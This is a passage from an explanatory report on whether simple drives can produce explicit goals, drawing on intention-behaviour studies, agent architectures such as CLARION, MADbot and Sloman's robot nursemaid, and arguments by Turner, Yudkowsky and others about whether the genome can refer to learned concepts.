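Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran avoided this problem in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006). They pooled 47 experiments that had randomly assigned people either to a treatment that strengthened an intention or to a control group, to see how much the treatment also changed behaviour. The averages of the two groups differed by 0.66 standard deviations for intentions (*d* = 0.66) and 0.36 for behaviour (*d* = 0.36).

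If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75 per cent of the control group, and did more of the intended behaviour than about 64 per cent. If the treatment had no effect, both figures would be 50 per cent. So intentions appear to influence what people do, but a large part of the change in intention is not reflected in behaviour.

These figures measure the effect of a change in intention, so they don't show that people carry out about half of what they intend. Some treatments may also have altered behaviour by another route, such as by teaching a skill. Failure of will doesn't explain the whole gap, because Webb and Sheeran found that intentions had less effect when people lacked control over the behaviour, as the hungry person does if the bus never comes, and when circumstances favoured habits.

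People can also fail earlier, by holding a goal and never working out what would achieve it. Anna Salamon argued in *Humans are not automatically strategic*, a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong, that this is normal. She grants that people have goals in some limited senses. They tell others what they are aiming for, look for activities that suit the role they see themselves in, and sometimes feel glad or disappointed at the result. But unless they make a point of it, they don't ask what they are trying to achieve or how they would know if they had achieved it. They also don't find out how other people have managed it, test several methods, or concentrate on the ones that work best.

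Salamon starts with another user's example of a man who wants above all to be a great comedian and prepares by watching reruns of a Garfield cartoon. She adds that people train for years "to make money" without spending a few hours comparing salaries, and that people who type all day never learn to touch-type. She writes that we remember our goal and "choose an action that feels associated with our goal" instead of reasoning from it. The man associates cartoons with comedy because both are funny. This is close to what Altmann and Trafton describe, except that here the association runs from a goal to an action, and the person doesn't check whether the action would help.

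Her explanation is that the part of the mind that reasons in words is much better at abstract thought than the systems that motivate behaviour. She can understand that the glass floor of a tall building is safe, or that ice cream is unhealthy, without her fear or appetite changing. People can retrain these reactions, for instance by walking across the glass until the fear fades, but they rarely think to do so.

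The post argues from examples and gives no data. The examples also allow a kinder reading. Looking for a better method takes time, and someone who has found one that works tolerably may be right to stop. Perhaps the would-be comedian mostly likes cartoons, in which case his stated goal is a poor guide to what motivates him, and his actions match his motivation closely. Salamon partly allows for this, since her list of things people don't automatically do includes making sure that a goal is really theirs.

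The post is most convincing as a description of how rarely people reason from a goal, which a planning program does all the time. STRIPS could act only by reasoning this way, while people can also act from habit or impulse and have to decide to plan.

### Staying with a chosen goal

People also make the opposite mistake and stick to a goal after something better has come along. The familiar explanation is the sunk-cost effect, in which people continue a project because they have already put time or money into it. Holton and colleagues argue in their 2025 review that this explanation is incomplete, because commitment begins before there is anything to lose. They describe an experiment by Chu and Schulz in which adults and children chose between two goals to pursue later. Some learned what each goal would require before they chose, and others learned only afterwards. The second group tended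 to stay with their choice after learning this, although they had not yet invested anything in it.

Holton's experiments suggest how this works. Participants made gradual progress towards a goal while receiving information about its value and that of the alternatives. Switching was sometimes in their interest. As they went on, they paid less attention to the alternatives, and the most committed participants were the worst at reporting what the alternatives had looked like. But they still noticed when their own goal lost value. They were more likely to give up a goal because it had got worse than because another had improved by the same amount.

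This is hard to reconcile with theories in which choosing a goal and pursuing it are entirely separate stages. Psychologists call these Rubicon models, after the river Caesar crossed with no way back. They explain persistence easily but have trouble explaining how people give up. Holton and colleagues favour a process that compares progress on the current goal with a stored standard, such as what one could normally expect, and reopens the choice only if progress falls short. Animals seem to use a similar rule to decide when to leave a patch of food.

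The same review describes an experiment in which people tended to choose a goal by habit, based on what had been rewarding before, and then plan flexibly how to reach it. A goal may therefore come from a much cruder process than the careful reasoning used to pursue it. For example, someone who can't find lasagne sheets in the usual shop will drive across town for them before considering a different recipe.

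Once people adopt a goal, it can also motivate them in place of their reasons for choosing it. Holton and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick: people take up a sport for the company or the exercise, but during the game they are moved by the urge to win. Holton and colleagues suggest that this is useful when the original reasons are too abstract to guide each action, and that people may therefore be more stubborn about climbing a mountain than about satisfying hunger. If so, the hungry person should be fairly easy to divert from the noodles, but nobody has yet established whether people differ in this way.

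### Persistence and lapses

Persistence and lapses are evidence about different links between what people want and what they do.

When someone eats a sandwich at the bus stop and still rides on to the restaurant, the link from motivation to the goal has failed. Arguably the person must still be motivated, or they would get off the bus, and Sidgwick's example suggests that they are. But in that case the goal is producing the motivation, whereas if a drive wrote the goals, we would expect the motivation to produce the goal.

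Stopping for a pastry on the way is a failure of the link from goal to action, and Webb and Sheeran's result is mainly evidence about that link. It can't show how much of the gap between intention and action comes from temptation, because people who forgot their intention or changed their mind would also have failed to act on it.

A reminder would help separate these cases. Suppose a person set out for the restaurant but ended up at home, and a friend mentions the noodles. If they say "oh no, the noodles" and go straight back out, they had an explicit goal and lost track of it. If they say they know they really ought to go but stay on the sofa, they have the goal, but it isn't controlling what they do. If they say they don't fancy noodles any more, nothing has failed, because the goal went when the motivation did. Without the reminder, all three evenings look the same from the outside. People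 evidently have explicit goals, but they store them unreliably and follow them only partially.

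## Can a program's drives produce explicit goals?

Researchers have been designing agents with something like drives since the 1960s, and in several of these designs the drives produce explicit goals. We can read the step in the program that turns a drive into a goal, but we can't look inside a hungry person and find the step at which hunger became the goal of eating noodles. These designs are therefore a good test of the claim that motivation is too simple to produce explicit goals.

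### Drives that interrupt

Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, tried to show how a program could serve several needs instead of one top-level goal. He assumed that the mind is a serial processor, which does only a few things at a time, so its needs must take turns. The simplest arrangement is a queue. A drive evokes a goal, such as seeking food. If the organism is idle, it starts a program suited to that goal; otherwise, the goal waits until the current program ends. That program can end without fully succeeding, because the result is good enough, time has run out or several methods have failed.

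A queue works only if each goal enters it early enough. Suppose the household robot's battery loses 5 percentage points an hour, its longest chore takes two hours and its slowest trip to a charger takes three. The charging goal has to enter the queue by the time the battery falls to 25 per cent, because the robot may have to finish the chore before it heads for the charger.

Simon thought queues were adequate only in a mild environment, so he added an interrupt system. A noticing process runs alongside the current program and can set it aside for something urgent. For a bodily need, the drive's level rises with the hours of deprivation until it reaches a threshold, when the goal becomes urgent and interrupts the program. A robot that can drop its chore could safely wait until its battery was at 15 per cent before recharging. Sudden noises and anxious memories can interrupt in the same way,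 and Simon equated much of what people call emotion with the working of this system.

A stack could hold both goals, with the charging goal on top of the vacuuming goal. The charging goal would be there because a drive had added it and, unlike a subgoal, would not serve the goal beneath it.

Simon concluded that reward, punishment and motivation in general "install and replace goal systems". This is nearly the opposite of the objection, but he said little about how hunger comes to evoke the goal of seeking food. He held that responses to interruption are either innate or learned, and gave the example of a trained soldier who hears aircraft approaching. Training has already attached a response to the sound, so the soldier's fear does not have to produce one.

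Another of Simon's examples suggests that a drive such as hunger supplies only a small part of a goal. A gentleman who wants dinner wants roast beef that somebody has cooked and paid for, and he wants to eat it with a knife and fork while wearing his dinner jacket. Simon saw no need to single out one of these criteria as "the goal", although he allowed that satisfying hunger might in some sense be more fundamental.

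### Motives that serve no further goal

If every goal needed another goal to explain it, the explanation would never end. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026) calls this regress the "homungoalus", after the homunculus, the little man in the head who would need a smaller man inside his own head. The paper puts a single unchangeable objective, such as exploration or survival, above all of an agent's drives and goals. A designer can implement this objective by having the agent maximise an internal reward.

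The philosopher Aaron Sloman ends the regress without appealing to a reward. In his account, evolution or a designer can give an agent a mechanism that generates a motive under certain conditions, and the agent then has that motive simply because of how it is built. Sloman later called this architecture-based motivation. A kitten might chase string because such a mechanism gives it the motive. The practice may be useful later, but the kitten need not have a goal of practising or expect to enjoy the chase.

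In *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) argue that people have many independent sources of motives, so no single top-level goal can explain their behaviour. Such an agent will generate more motives than it has time to think about, so they put a filter in front of deliberation. Each motive has an "insistence", a rough measure of its importance and urgency that the agent computes quickly. A motive gets through only if its insistence exceeds a threshold, which rises when the agent is busy with something important. The filter has to be crude, because careful assessment would use up the thinking time it is meant to protect, and so it will sometimes stop a motive that mattered.

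Once motives get through, the agent can assess them more carefully. It can consider how important and urgent each one is, how much it would take to satisfy, and whether there is an opportunity to satisfy it easily. Beaudoin and Sloman doubt that the agent can always rank them. If one goal is good for a person's health and another for their friendships, there may be no common scale for comparing them.

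The proposal illustrates its design with a robot nursemaid that looks after robot babies with the help of simpler robot nannies. When a nanny finds a baby with a low battery, it sends a signal that contains the baby's identity, position and charge, and an intensity that increases as the charge falls. The intensity determines the signal's insistence. The proposal lists eleven kinds of signal, including ones for a baby near a ditch, a baby that hits others and a dead robot. Most have a standard response, such as getting a baby with a low battery to the recharge point.

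In a sample scenario, the nursemaid is deciding what to do about one baby's battery when she infers that another baby is missing. She asks the nannies to report what they can see, then returns to the battery problem while she waits. Meanwhile, she ignores a third baby whose charge is also low. Beaudoin was still writing the program in 1991, so the scenario specifies how the nursemaid should behave rather than recording a test. It still shows that a loose link between motivation and deliberation can be intentional, since the nursemaid ignores the third baby's real need so that she can finish thinking about something else.

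### CLARION's drives vote for goals

CLARION is a cognitive architecture developed by the cognitive scientist Ron Sun. Wilson, Helie and Sun explain in *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems* that CLARION's drives are implicit and its goals explicit. Drives are diffuse and mostly built in, and many can be active at once. They include food, water and avoiding danger, as well as social needs such as affiliation, recognition and fairness. Goals are more specific, and the agent pursues only one at a time.

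The general formula for the strength of a drive is

*strength* = *gain* × *stimulus* × *deficit* + *baseline*

The deficit is how far the need is unmet, and the stimulus is how strongly the agent's surroundings or thoughts bear on it. The gain and baseline are constants that differ from drive to drive. Because the formula multiplies stimulus by deficit, a drive with no stimulus falls to its baseline however great the deficit is. That would be a bad way to model hunger, since a starving person in an empty room would hardly feel it. Wilson and colleagues therefore give food a different formula, and their sample constants for food and affiliation are

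*food* = 0.95 × max(0.30 × *deficit*, *stimulus* × *deficit*)

*affiliation* = 0.50 × *stimulus* × *deficit* + 0.20

Suppose the hungry person has a food deficit of 0.8, and a smell on the stairs provides a stimulus of 0.5. The food drive has a strength of 0.95 × 0.40, or 0.38. Without the smell, it would still be 0.23. The person is also a little lonely, with a deficit of 0.6 and a stimulus of 0.5, so the affiliation drive has a strength of 0.35.

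CLARION then scores each possible goal. It multiplies the strength of each drive by the goal's relevance to that drive, which measures how well the goal has satisfied the drive in the past, and adds up the results. One drive can therefore add to the scores of several goals, and a stronger drive adds more. The table uses invented relevance values for three goals.

| Goal | Relevance to food | Relevance to affiliation | Score |
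|---|---|---|---|
| Eat at the noodle restaurant where a friend works | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.304 + 0.175 = 0.479 |
| Buy a sandwich at the corner shop | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.342 + 0.035 = 0.377 |
| Phone the friend | 0 | 0.9 | 0 + 0.315 = 0.315 |

The restaurant wins the vote, although it is not the best goal for either drive. CLARION can also use a winner-take-all method, in which only the strongest drive counts. Here that is the drive for food, so the person would buy a sandwich. Wilson and colleagues prefer voting, which works much better than a single goal at the bottom of a stack when a person has two motives for crossing town.

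They also give the current goal a bonus, so that the agent does not keep switching goals. Suppose the person eats a sandwich at the bus stop and the food deficit falls to 0.1. The strength of the food drive drops to about 0.05 and the restaurant's score to 0.213, while phoning the friend still scores 0.315. Without a bonus, the person would abandon the trip and make the call. With a bonus of, say, 0.15, the restaurant scores 0.363 and the person gets on the bus anyway. The explicit goal remains after most of the need that produced it has gone, but only because of the bonus the designer chose.

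CLARION can store its goals on a stack or on a list. On the list, goals have no fixed order and compete to become active, much as they do in Altmann and Trafton's model of memory. The program chooses a goal at random, but more active goals are more likely to be chosen. A person using a list could alternate between phoning the friend and getting to the restaurant, which a stack would not allow. Wilson and colleagues call the stack too idealistic for realistic modelling, but note that a list can approximate a stack's behaviour when a task needs it.

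A separate part of CLARION, the meta-cognitive subsystem, sets the goal. It usually does this quickly, through an implicit network rather than explicit reasoning. So a fairly simple mechanism that doesn't deliberate determines the explicit goal that deliberation will work on. If the objection is that no such mechanism is possible, CLARION is a counterexample.

It is less clear that CLARION's drives could produce a new goal. Sun (2009), in *Motivational Representations within a Computational Cognitive Architecture*, says that an agent may generate explicit goals "on the fly" based on its drives. But the voting formula can only score a goal that the agent already has in some form, and an untried goal has no record from which to calculate its relevance.

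The simulations don't settle whether drives can produce explicit goals. In one, the program answers questions such as whether Henry Kissinger is 6 feet 6 inches tall. It starts with the goal of ordinary inference. When that produces nothing, it switches to the goal of reasoning from its lack of knowledge, and concludes that Kissinger isn't that tall because it would know if he were. No drive causes this switch. In another simulation, which models how people fall back on stereotypes, a drive for honour affects how much control explicit rules have over a response, but it does not choose a goal.

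### MADbot and the flat battery

Coddington's MADbot uses a simpler connection between drives and goals than CLARION. It controls a rover in a simplified version of Mars exploration. Each of its motivations tracks a quantity, and when the quantity crosses a threshold, the program sends a goal to a planner. Four of the motivations work like this:

| Motivation | Quantity | Threshold | Goal sent to the planner |
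|---|---|---|---|
| Conserve energy | battery charge, initially 100 | below 40 | have recharged |
| Acquire data | time since the last panoramic picture | above 100 | have a panoramic picture |
| Relocalise | distance since the rover last checked its position | above 60 | have checked its position |
| Communicate data | free storage space, initially 30 | below 10 | have sent the pictures to the lander |

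In Coddington's example, the rover starts with two goals from outside, each to photograph an object. By the time it has photographed the first, 116 units of time have passed, so the planner receives the goal of getting a panoramic picture and adapts the plan to include it. A few moves later, the battery is down to 30, and the planner receives the goal of recharging. After the rover achieves its two original goals, the motivations keep generating more indefinitely. A motivation does nothing more complicated than compare two numbers, but it adds explicit goals that a planner can reason from.

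The rover may run flat even though its motivation has produced the right goal. In this version the planner has no model of the battery, so it treats recharging like any other goal, and it often puts a new goal at the end of the plan. If it did so here, the rover would first drive to the second object and photograph it, which would leave it with 15 units of charge. It would then need 20 units to go back through the waypoint it had just left to the charger it had passed earlier.

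Coddington's alternative is to build the thresholds into the planner's model of the rover's actions. The planner can then include a move only if it will leave the charge at or above the threshold, and it adds a recharge wherever the plan would otherwise break this rule. Coddington calls the resulting goals implicit because no separate motivation generates them. In this report's terms they are still explicit, since the planner represents the battery condition and plans to meet it. But they are always subgoals, so if nobody gives this version of the rover a goal from outside, it has no reason to move and never needs to recharge.

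Coddington tested the alternative on three existing planners, with all four motivations built into the model. Metric-FF found no plan, and LPG-td ran out of time after 30 minutes, though both produced plans quickly when the model included only one or two motivations. SGPlan found a plan that kept every quantity within its limits but included unnecessary actions. It failed when Coddington removed one of the two chargers from the map without increasing how much charge the battery could take on.

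These trials used one small problem and didn't measure how often the threshold version would leave the rover stranded. Still, they suggest a trade-off: a planner that models the rover's needs can protect them better, but the added complexity may keep it from finding a plan. Coddington proposed a compromise in which the planner models the two needs that could disable the rover if unmet, its battery charge and its sense of position, while motivations generate goals for taking pictures and transmitting data.

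### Selecting a goal and composing one

In *A survey of motivation frameworks for intelligent systems*, Hawes divides the problem into encoding drives, generating goals and selecting among them. The designs above are strong on different parts. CLARION has detailed formulas for encoding drives and choosing a goal, but its account of how new goals become candidates is much less detailed. MADbot generates goals by a fixed rule and leaves the choice between conflicting goals to a component that Coddington had not yet developed. Beaudoin and Sloman describe how to select among goals at length, but their nursemaid generates goals by attaching standard responses to a list of possible problems.

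In each case, generating a goal depends on work that a designer has already done. Coddington wrote the goal of recharging and the rule that connects it to a low battery. The motivation determines when the planner receives that goal, but not what the goal is. A drive *selects* a goal if it activates a description already available to it, and *composes* a goal if it combines concepts into a new description. MADbot's motivations select from a list with one goal for each need. CLARION's drives select from a longer list, and more than one drive can select the same goal, but they don't compose new goals.

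Some cases fall between the two. The nursemaid's low-battery signal is a template with blanks for the baby, its position and its charge, so it can lead to goals about babies that did not exist when the designer wrote it. Hawes, Hanheide and colleagues (2010), in *Dora The Explorer*, gave their mobile robot Dora a drive to explore. A designer could serve a drive like this with the template "have visited X", where X is any place the robot has not been. The robot would then form goals about rooms the designer had never heard of. But it could not form the goal of finding out who used to live there unless somebody had written a template for that too.

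In *A Framework for Goal Generation and Management*, Hanheide, Hawes and colleagues (2010) say an advantage of such a framework is that it gives designers a place to put knowledge about a particular setting. That is good engineering, but it means the designer is partly responsible for how clever the drives seem. The goals may also be modest. Morignot and Hayes-Roth describe an agent that uses its motivations both to generate its own goals and to choose among goals from others, and they report that its own goals usually lead to plans with a single action.

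A menu of goals doesn't help an agent when none of them applies. In *la VIDA*, Addison (2024) imagines a household robot called Alfred who is separated from his family on a sea voyage and ends up on an unknown island. His battery is full and all his parts work, but there is no rubbish to collect, laundry to wash or floor to vacuum. Addison works on goal reasoning, a field of AI that studies agents that choose and manage their own goals. A goal-reasoning system must represent its goals explicitly, form new ones in response to some trigger and keep track of them.

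Addison's solution gives Alfred a personality, values and drives, and has him choose goals that are useful and consistent with them. In experiments, the version with a motivation system achieved more useful goals on average than a version without it. However, Alfred chooses from a library of possible goals. Each entry lists the drives it serves, its difficulty, its usefulness and when it applies, and Addison wrote most of this by hand. Addison calls the current contents a toy set, to be replaced by a much larger one. A larger library would help Alfred on more islands, but someone would still have to think of the goals in advance.

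Selection is still important. MADbot puts an explicit goal on a stack just by comparing two numbers, which disproves the general claim that a simple mechanism can't do so. A drive that selects from a short list of goals may be enough if a planner can compose the subgoals. The household robot has few needs, each easy to describe in advance, so its drives could supply every bottom goal it requires.

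The objection is more plausible for needs that are hard to describe in advance. CLARION includes a drive for fairness, but it is hard to say which item on the menu would match it. "Be fair" is too vague to plan from, and a goal that is precise enough, such as "Have paid Anna back for the concert tickets", depends on concepts a person learns after birth, such as debts, concerts and Anna, so it could not be on an evolved menu. The objection therefore has to rest on what it takes for a drive to refer to learned concepts, not on simplicity alone.

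## Why might motivation be too simple to write explicit goals?

No single text seems to contain the full argument that a drive can't write a goal about something the agent only learns of later. Several writers have stated parts of it, mostly while discussing evolution and the brain rather than goal stacks.

The blogger Scott Alexander describes the division of labour in *Willpower, Human and Machine*. Evolution gave him hunger, and he worked out for himself that he could satisfy it by opening the fridge and eating a slice of cheese. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, explained in two essays of 2007, *Thou Art Godshatter* and *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism*, why natural selection produced drives like this and not the goal of reproducing. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that the genome, an organism's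 complete set of DNA, can't refer to concepts that the organism has yet to learn. Together, their points make an argument with four premises:

1. The machinery of motivation is simple, and its design is complete before the agent starts to learn.
2. Explicit goals consist of concepts that the agent learns during its life.
3. To write an explicit goal, a mechanism has to find the concepts that the goal mentions and combine them.
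4. Machinery that predates those concepts can't contain information about where the agent will store them or what they will mean.

Therefore, the machinery of motivation can't write explicit goals.

The last three premises would also rule out a very complicated mechanism if its design was complete before learning began, so "too early" would describe the problem better than "too simple". Turner reasons in the opposite direction, inferring that whatever the genome specifies directly is probably fairly simple because the genome can't refer to learned concepts.

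We can test the argument on two goals. "Get out of debt" is an ordinary explicit goal that no drive seems to describe. "Have descendants" is the goal we would most expect people to have if natural selection could install explicit goals.

### Drives come first

Yudkowsky illustrates the first premise with a squirrel eating a nut. The squirrel turns some of the nut into fat, lives off the fat through the winter, mates, and has offspring the next year. No squirrel can represent that chain of causes, and none needs to, because squirrels with the right appetites leave more descendants.

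Natural selection is slow, however. A simple beneficial mutation takes hundreds of generations to spread through a population, and a complex adaptation takes thousands or even millions. No nut tree lasts that long, so each squirrel has to learn where the trees are. Selection can provide a sensor that detects calories and a rule that strengthens the habit of eating whatever sets it off. The rule could hardly be based on offspring, because the squirrel would have to wait months to learn whether eating the nut had helped.

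The built-in signals therefore stand in for reproductive success without describing it, and they sometimes lead to behavior that doesn't promote it. The first two examples below are Yudkowsky's, and the others come from a reader's comment on Turner's post.

| What natural selection favoured | What it built in | Where the two come apart |
|---|---|---|
| Getting enough calories to survive | Pleasure in sweet and fatty food | Cookies, when food is plentiful |
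| Conceiving offspring | Sexual pleasure | Condoms |
| A chick staying near its parents | Following large things that move nearby | A chick that follows a human or a glider |
| Not mating with close relatives | Lack of attraction to childhood companions | Relatives who grew up apart |

An animal can be good at planning and still be unable to represent the goal of having descendants. Chimpanzees can learn to choose a key that starts a series of five locked boxes leading to food over a key that starts a series leading nowhere. But Yudkowsky points out that connecting food to reproductive success takes much more abstract reasoning. By the time human ancestors could reason like that, they already had appetites, and they used their new ability to satisfy them.

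In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagines people born with the concept of inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success in passing on one's genes through children or other relatives) and a library of strategies for achieving it. They would eat because they knew that people who starve have no children, and would give up sweets if sweets stopped helping. He thinks such a design is possible in principle, but that evolution can't rebuild a whole brain around it at once.

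Few people organise their lives around having as many descendants as possible. This fits Turner's claim that the genome can't refer to learned concepts, but it fits equally well with Yudkowsky's explanation that evolution merely had no practical route to a different design. The absence of the goal therefore doesn't show that the genome couldn't specify it.

There are also reasons to doubt that motivation is simple. One reader of Turner's post argues that evolution had produced elaborate control systems long before it produced brains like ours. A single cell can grow into an elephant, and organisms with no nervous system find food, avoid danger and reproduce. On this view, newer parts of the brain connect to the older systems through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state. By learning to predict states such as hunger, the brain also learns what affects them in the world.

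Turner agreed that the post should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it gives the genome access to abstract concepts. The reader's example, that just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off bodily fear, shows that learned thoughts can trigger old reactions. It doesn't show that the old machinery can tell one learned thought from another. An unpaid loan and an approaching exam may both make someone's stomach churn, and the churning alone doesn't identify which of them is the problem.

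Motivation also isn't entirely fixed. A comment on *The heritability of human values* points out that innate rewards differ between stages of life, as when the sex drive increases at puberty. A defender of the argument can accept this, because the premise only requires that the machinery's design doesn't depend on what the agent learns, and puberty arrives whether or not a teenager has learned anything about sex.

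A more serious difficulty is that much motivation is learned. A motivation system includes evaluations as well as drives. For example, someone who grew up in a family that dreaded creditors may feel ashamed at the sight of an unpaid bill. That reaction developed together with the concept of debt, which explains how it can refer to debt. Similarly, if AI training adjusts an entire neural network, the parts that evaluate situations can come to depend on concepts that other parts are learning at the same time.

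The argument that motivation is too simple to write explicit goals can only be about the part of motivation that is in place before learning begins. Something has to train the learned evaluations, and in a person this is plausibly the innate machinery in the end. But learned motivation might be able to write explicit goals even if the innate machinery that trained it could not.

### Innate detectors

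The second premise, that explicit goals consist of learned concepts, is easy to accept for the goal "get out of debt". Nobody is born with the concept of debt, and learning it depends on learning about money, promises and other people. Having descendants is a simpler idea, but it also has to be learned, since children don't at first know where babies come from.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes compares everything a person knows through this sort of learning to a vast number of unlabelled data entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". Some of these entries are about debt, but none is labelled "debt", so an innate circuit can't look them up by that word.

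But some concepts may be innate. A chick might respond to its mother's call the first time it hears it, and a monkey might recoil from the first snake it sees. If these animals have innate concepts of "mother" and "snake", then goals such as "be near mother" might contain nothing learned. One reader of Turner's post suggests that people, similarly, might be born with a coarse model of the world that already includes "other humans", which learning then refines. Innate rewards could refer to the concepts in this model without any need for a search.

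Turner accepts innate detectors but doesn't think they amount to concepts. The nerve cells that carry signals out of the eye are in a predictable place, so the genome could specify a circuit that connects to them, responds to cute faces and releases a reward. *Inner alignment in the brain* describes a second visual system, in the midbrain, which detects a black scuttling thing and triggers a reaction. A detector of this kind responds to what is in front of the eyes, which doesn't explain how someone can plan to keep spiders out of the bathroom when no spiders are there.

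The innate part may also be smaller than it looks. According to another comment on Turner's post, researchers used to think people had a built-in fear of snakes and spiders, but more recent work suggests they have only a tendency to pay extra attention to those shapes. This attention makes them more likely to learn to fear snakes and spiders.

Even basic vision seems to depend partly on experience. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Segall and colleagues tested people in 16 societies in the 1960s. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, but the illusion had no measurable effect on San foragers in the Kalahari. They suggested that growing up among rooms with square corners might produce the illusion. This is a good reason to be careful about calling a perceptual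 ability innate, though it isn't evidence that people have no innate detectors for faces or snakes.

None of this rules out a coarse inborn model of the world. If people have one, the premise is wrong about some goals that concern other people. It would still be right about debt, and probably about descendants, because an inborn concept of a baby does not distinguish one's own grandchild from anybody else's.

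### Tying a signal to a concept

The third premise is that a mechanism must find a concept before using it in a goal. Learning may make this unnecessary. If a fixed signal and a learned concept are regularly active at the same time, the brain can connect them without any innate mechanism searching for the concept.

A reader of Turner's post calls one version of this "proxy matching". The genome specifies a crude circuit that responds to roughly the right things at a critical stage of development, and a learned circuit that responds to the same things gradually takes over. The usual example is imprinting, in which a newly hatched chick becomes attached to whatever it sees moving nearby. Its crude circuit responds to large moving things, which are nearly always its parents, and the chick soon follows only them. The proposal explains why a chick that meets a person or a glider at the critical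 time can mistakenly become attached to that instead.

The same reader tries to extend the idea to jealousy. First, attraction becomes tied to a particular person. Then other innate circuits respond to signs of interest such as gaze, smiling and touch, and together these pick out the situation in which the person one wants is attracted to someone else. Turner was not convinced this shows that the genome can reliably locate learned concepts. The reader answered that it works reasonably reliably, as long as childhood is reasonably normal. The account is ingenious, but the reader built it to fit what is already known about jealousy, so it needs an independent test.

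Another reader pointed out that imprinting could work in two ways. The crude circuit might give the innate machinery a lasting connection to the chick's learned concept of its mother, or it might only produce a reward when the mother is near, so that the chick learns to do whatever keeps her near. The reader suspects that both happen. With a lasting connection, the innate machinery could fill in a template, like the signal in Beaudoin and Sloman's nursemaid that has a blank for the baby that needs charging. A chick with the template "be near X" and a connection to its concept of its mother would have everything it needed for an explicit goal about her. A reward alone would not provide that connection.

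The argument can accommodate an apparent counterexample in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*. The genome seems to have given rats the goal "when in a salt-deprived state, try to eat salt", apparently before they were ever short of salt. But the taste of salt reaches the brain by a fixed route, so the innate machinery only has to make that taste attractive when the body lacks salt. It doesn't have to find a learned concept of salt, because the rat can learn which places and objects predict the taste. The rat's goal may not be explicit either, because an animal can head for whatever predicts an attractive taste without reasoning from a description of having eaten salt.

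No innate circuit detects debt as directly as the tongue detects salt, but learning can attach a feeling to it. After enough threatening letters, lost sleep and arguments with a partner about money, a person finds the thought of the debt unpleasant and the thought of being free of it a relief. *Inner alignment in the brain* uses "I want to get out of debt" as an example of an explicit goal that the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, creates for itself. Such goals depend in some way on reward signals, but the signals don't determine them exactly.

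Innate machinery could also write a goal without locating any of the concepts in it. Suppose the brain keeps the current thought in a fixed place, and the machinery copies that thought onto a goal stack whenever it brings enough relief. If the thought is "I could get out of debt", that goal goes onto the stack. The machinery would need information about where the current thought is, but none about debt.

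These writings contain no evidence that the brain has such a copier. But the argument doesn't rule one out, so the third premise is too strong. A mechanism has to find and combine concepts to *compose* a goal, but not to store one that deliberation has composed. If the debtor had thought of moving abroad and leaving no address, and had felt the same relief, the copier would have stored that goal instead.

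### Finding a concept without an address

The fourth premise is Turner's main contribution. Turner begins with an engineer who wants to build an AI that values trees and plans to write a function that counts the trees in the AI's learned model of the world. The engineer probably can't write this function before training, because nobody knows which patterns inside the network will represent trees. The genome is in a similar position with the brain. The cortex probably starts out with more or less random connections, and even the broad area that handles language differs from person to person. So the genome can't specify a circuit that responds when, and only when, a person is thinking about death.

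Concepts might still end up in similar places relative to one another. One reader compares this to the game Codenames, in which players rely on a shared sense of how closely words are related. If the genome specified the distances between concepts and the locations of a few basic sensations, such as something hot touching an elbow, that might be enough to determine where everything else goes.

Turner replies that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently, so their concept of a person is probably somewhere else, and a circuit that relied on the usual location would miss it. Yet blind people care about others as much as sighted people do. Turner concludes that either there is no such circuit, or it isn't an important reason why people care about one another. He considers this decisive, but nobody knows whether differences in the brain's physical layout affect the arrangement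 that such a circuit would rely on. The blind case is strong evidence against a circuit that depends on a fixed physical map, but weaker evidence against other ways of finding a concept.

The genome could also use examples to pick out a concept. Another reader imagines that it encodes about ten pictures of trees. Once the brain has developed, a search process finds whichever neuron responds most strongly to all of them. The reader doesn't believe that this literally happens, but the example shows that a mechanism can find a concept without being given its location in advance. The examples need not be pictures. Death could be identified as whatever tends to follow serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves other creatures unable to do anything. People in different cultures disagree about ghosts, but they all expect a dead lion to stop being dangerous, and that may be enough to pick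 out the right concept.

Critics of the idea that people have an innate aversion to death replied that children often have to be told that death is bad, and that it isn't just a long sleep. If the aversion were innate, one would expect children to dislike death as soon as they understood it. An innate aversion may not be needed, since people can see that dying would be bad for almost everything else they care about. The same reasoning would make someone averse to having their arm turned into a balloon animal, though evolution could not have selected for that specific aversion.

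It is hard to see what examples could pick out debt, since our ancestors on the savannah had no bank loans. They presumably had favours to return, and a concept that formed around favours might later have stretched to cover money, but the genome would still be far from specifying the goal "get out of debt".

A crying infant would pick out the concept of babies in general rather than descendants. One reader proposes a cleverer method, in which a circuit stores the faces of people who smell like amniotic fluid (the liquid that surrounds a baby in the womb) and links them to reward. That would usually pick out a person's family. Turner agrees that the genome could do this but doubts that it would locate the person's concept of family. The doubt seems justified for descendants, because the stored faces can't include a grandchild who hasn't been born.

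Finding a concept once would also not be enough. One example, from a comment on Byrnes's *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, is a circuit that responds to thoughts of "my kid". The child changes with age, and the parent's learned patterns shift as the parent learns other things. The circuit would have to keep relearning what to respond to, or it would slowly become less accurate.

Turner thinks the genome's access to learned concepts is very unlikely to explain much, though not impossible. Turner first put the chance that evolution had found a workaround at under 4 per cent, raised it to about 8 per cent for "several interesting mental events" after a conversation with Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3 per cent. The last change was partly due to an old dispute about chicks. Konrad Lorenz had called their pecking innate, but others traced it to movements that chicks make inside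 the egg. The example shows that calling a behaviour innate can hide how it develops, but it has little bearing on whether the genome can find a concept. An estimate of 3 per cent seems overconfident when so much about the brain's learned representations is unknown.

### Engineers can look inside

The fourth premise depends on when the machinery is built. Evolution can't intervene partway through a childhood to attach something to the concept of debt wherever it has formed, but engineers can stop training an AI, examine it and change it.

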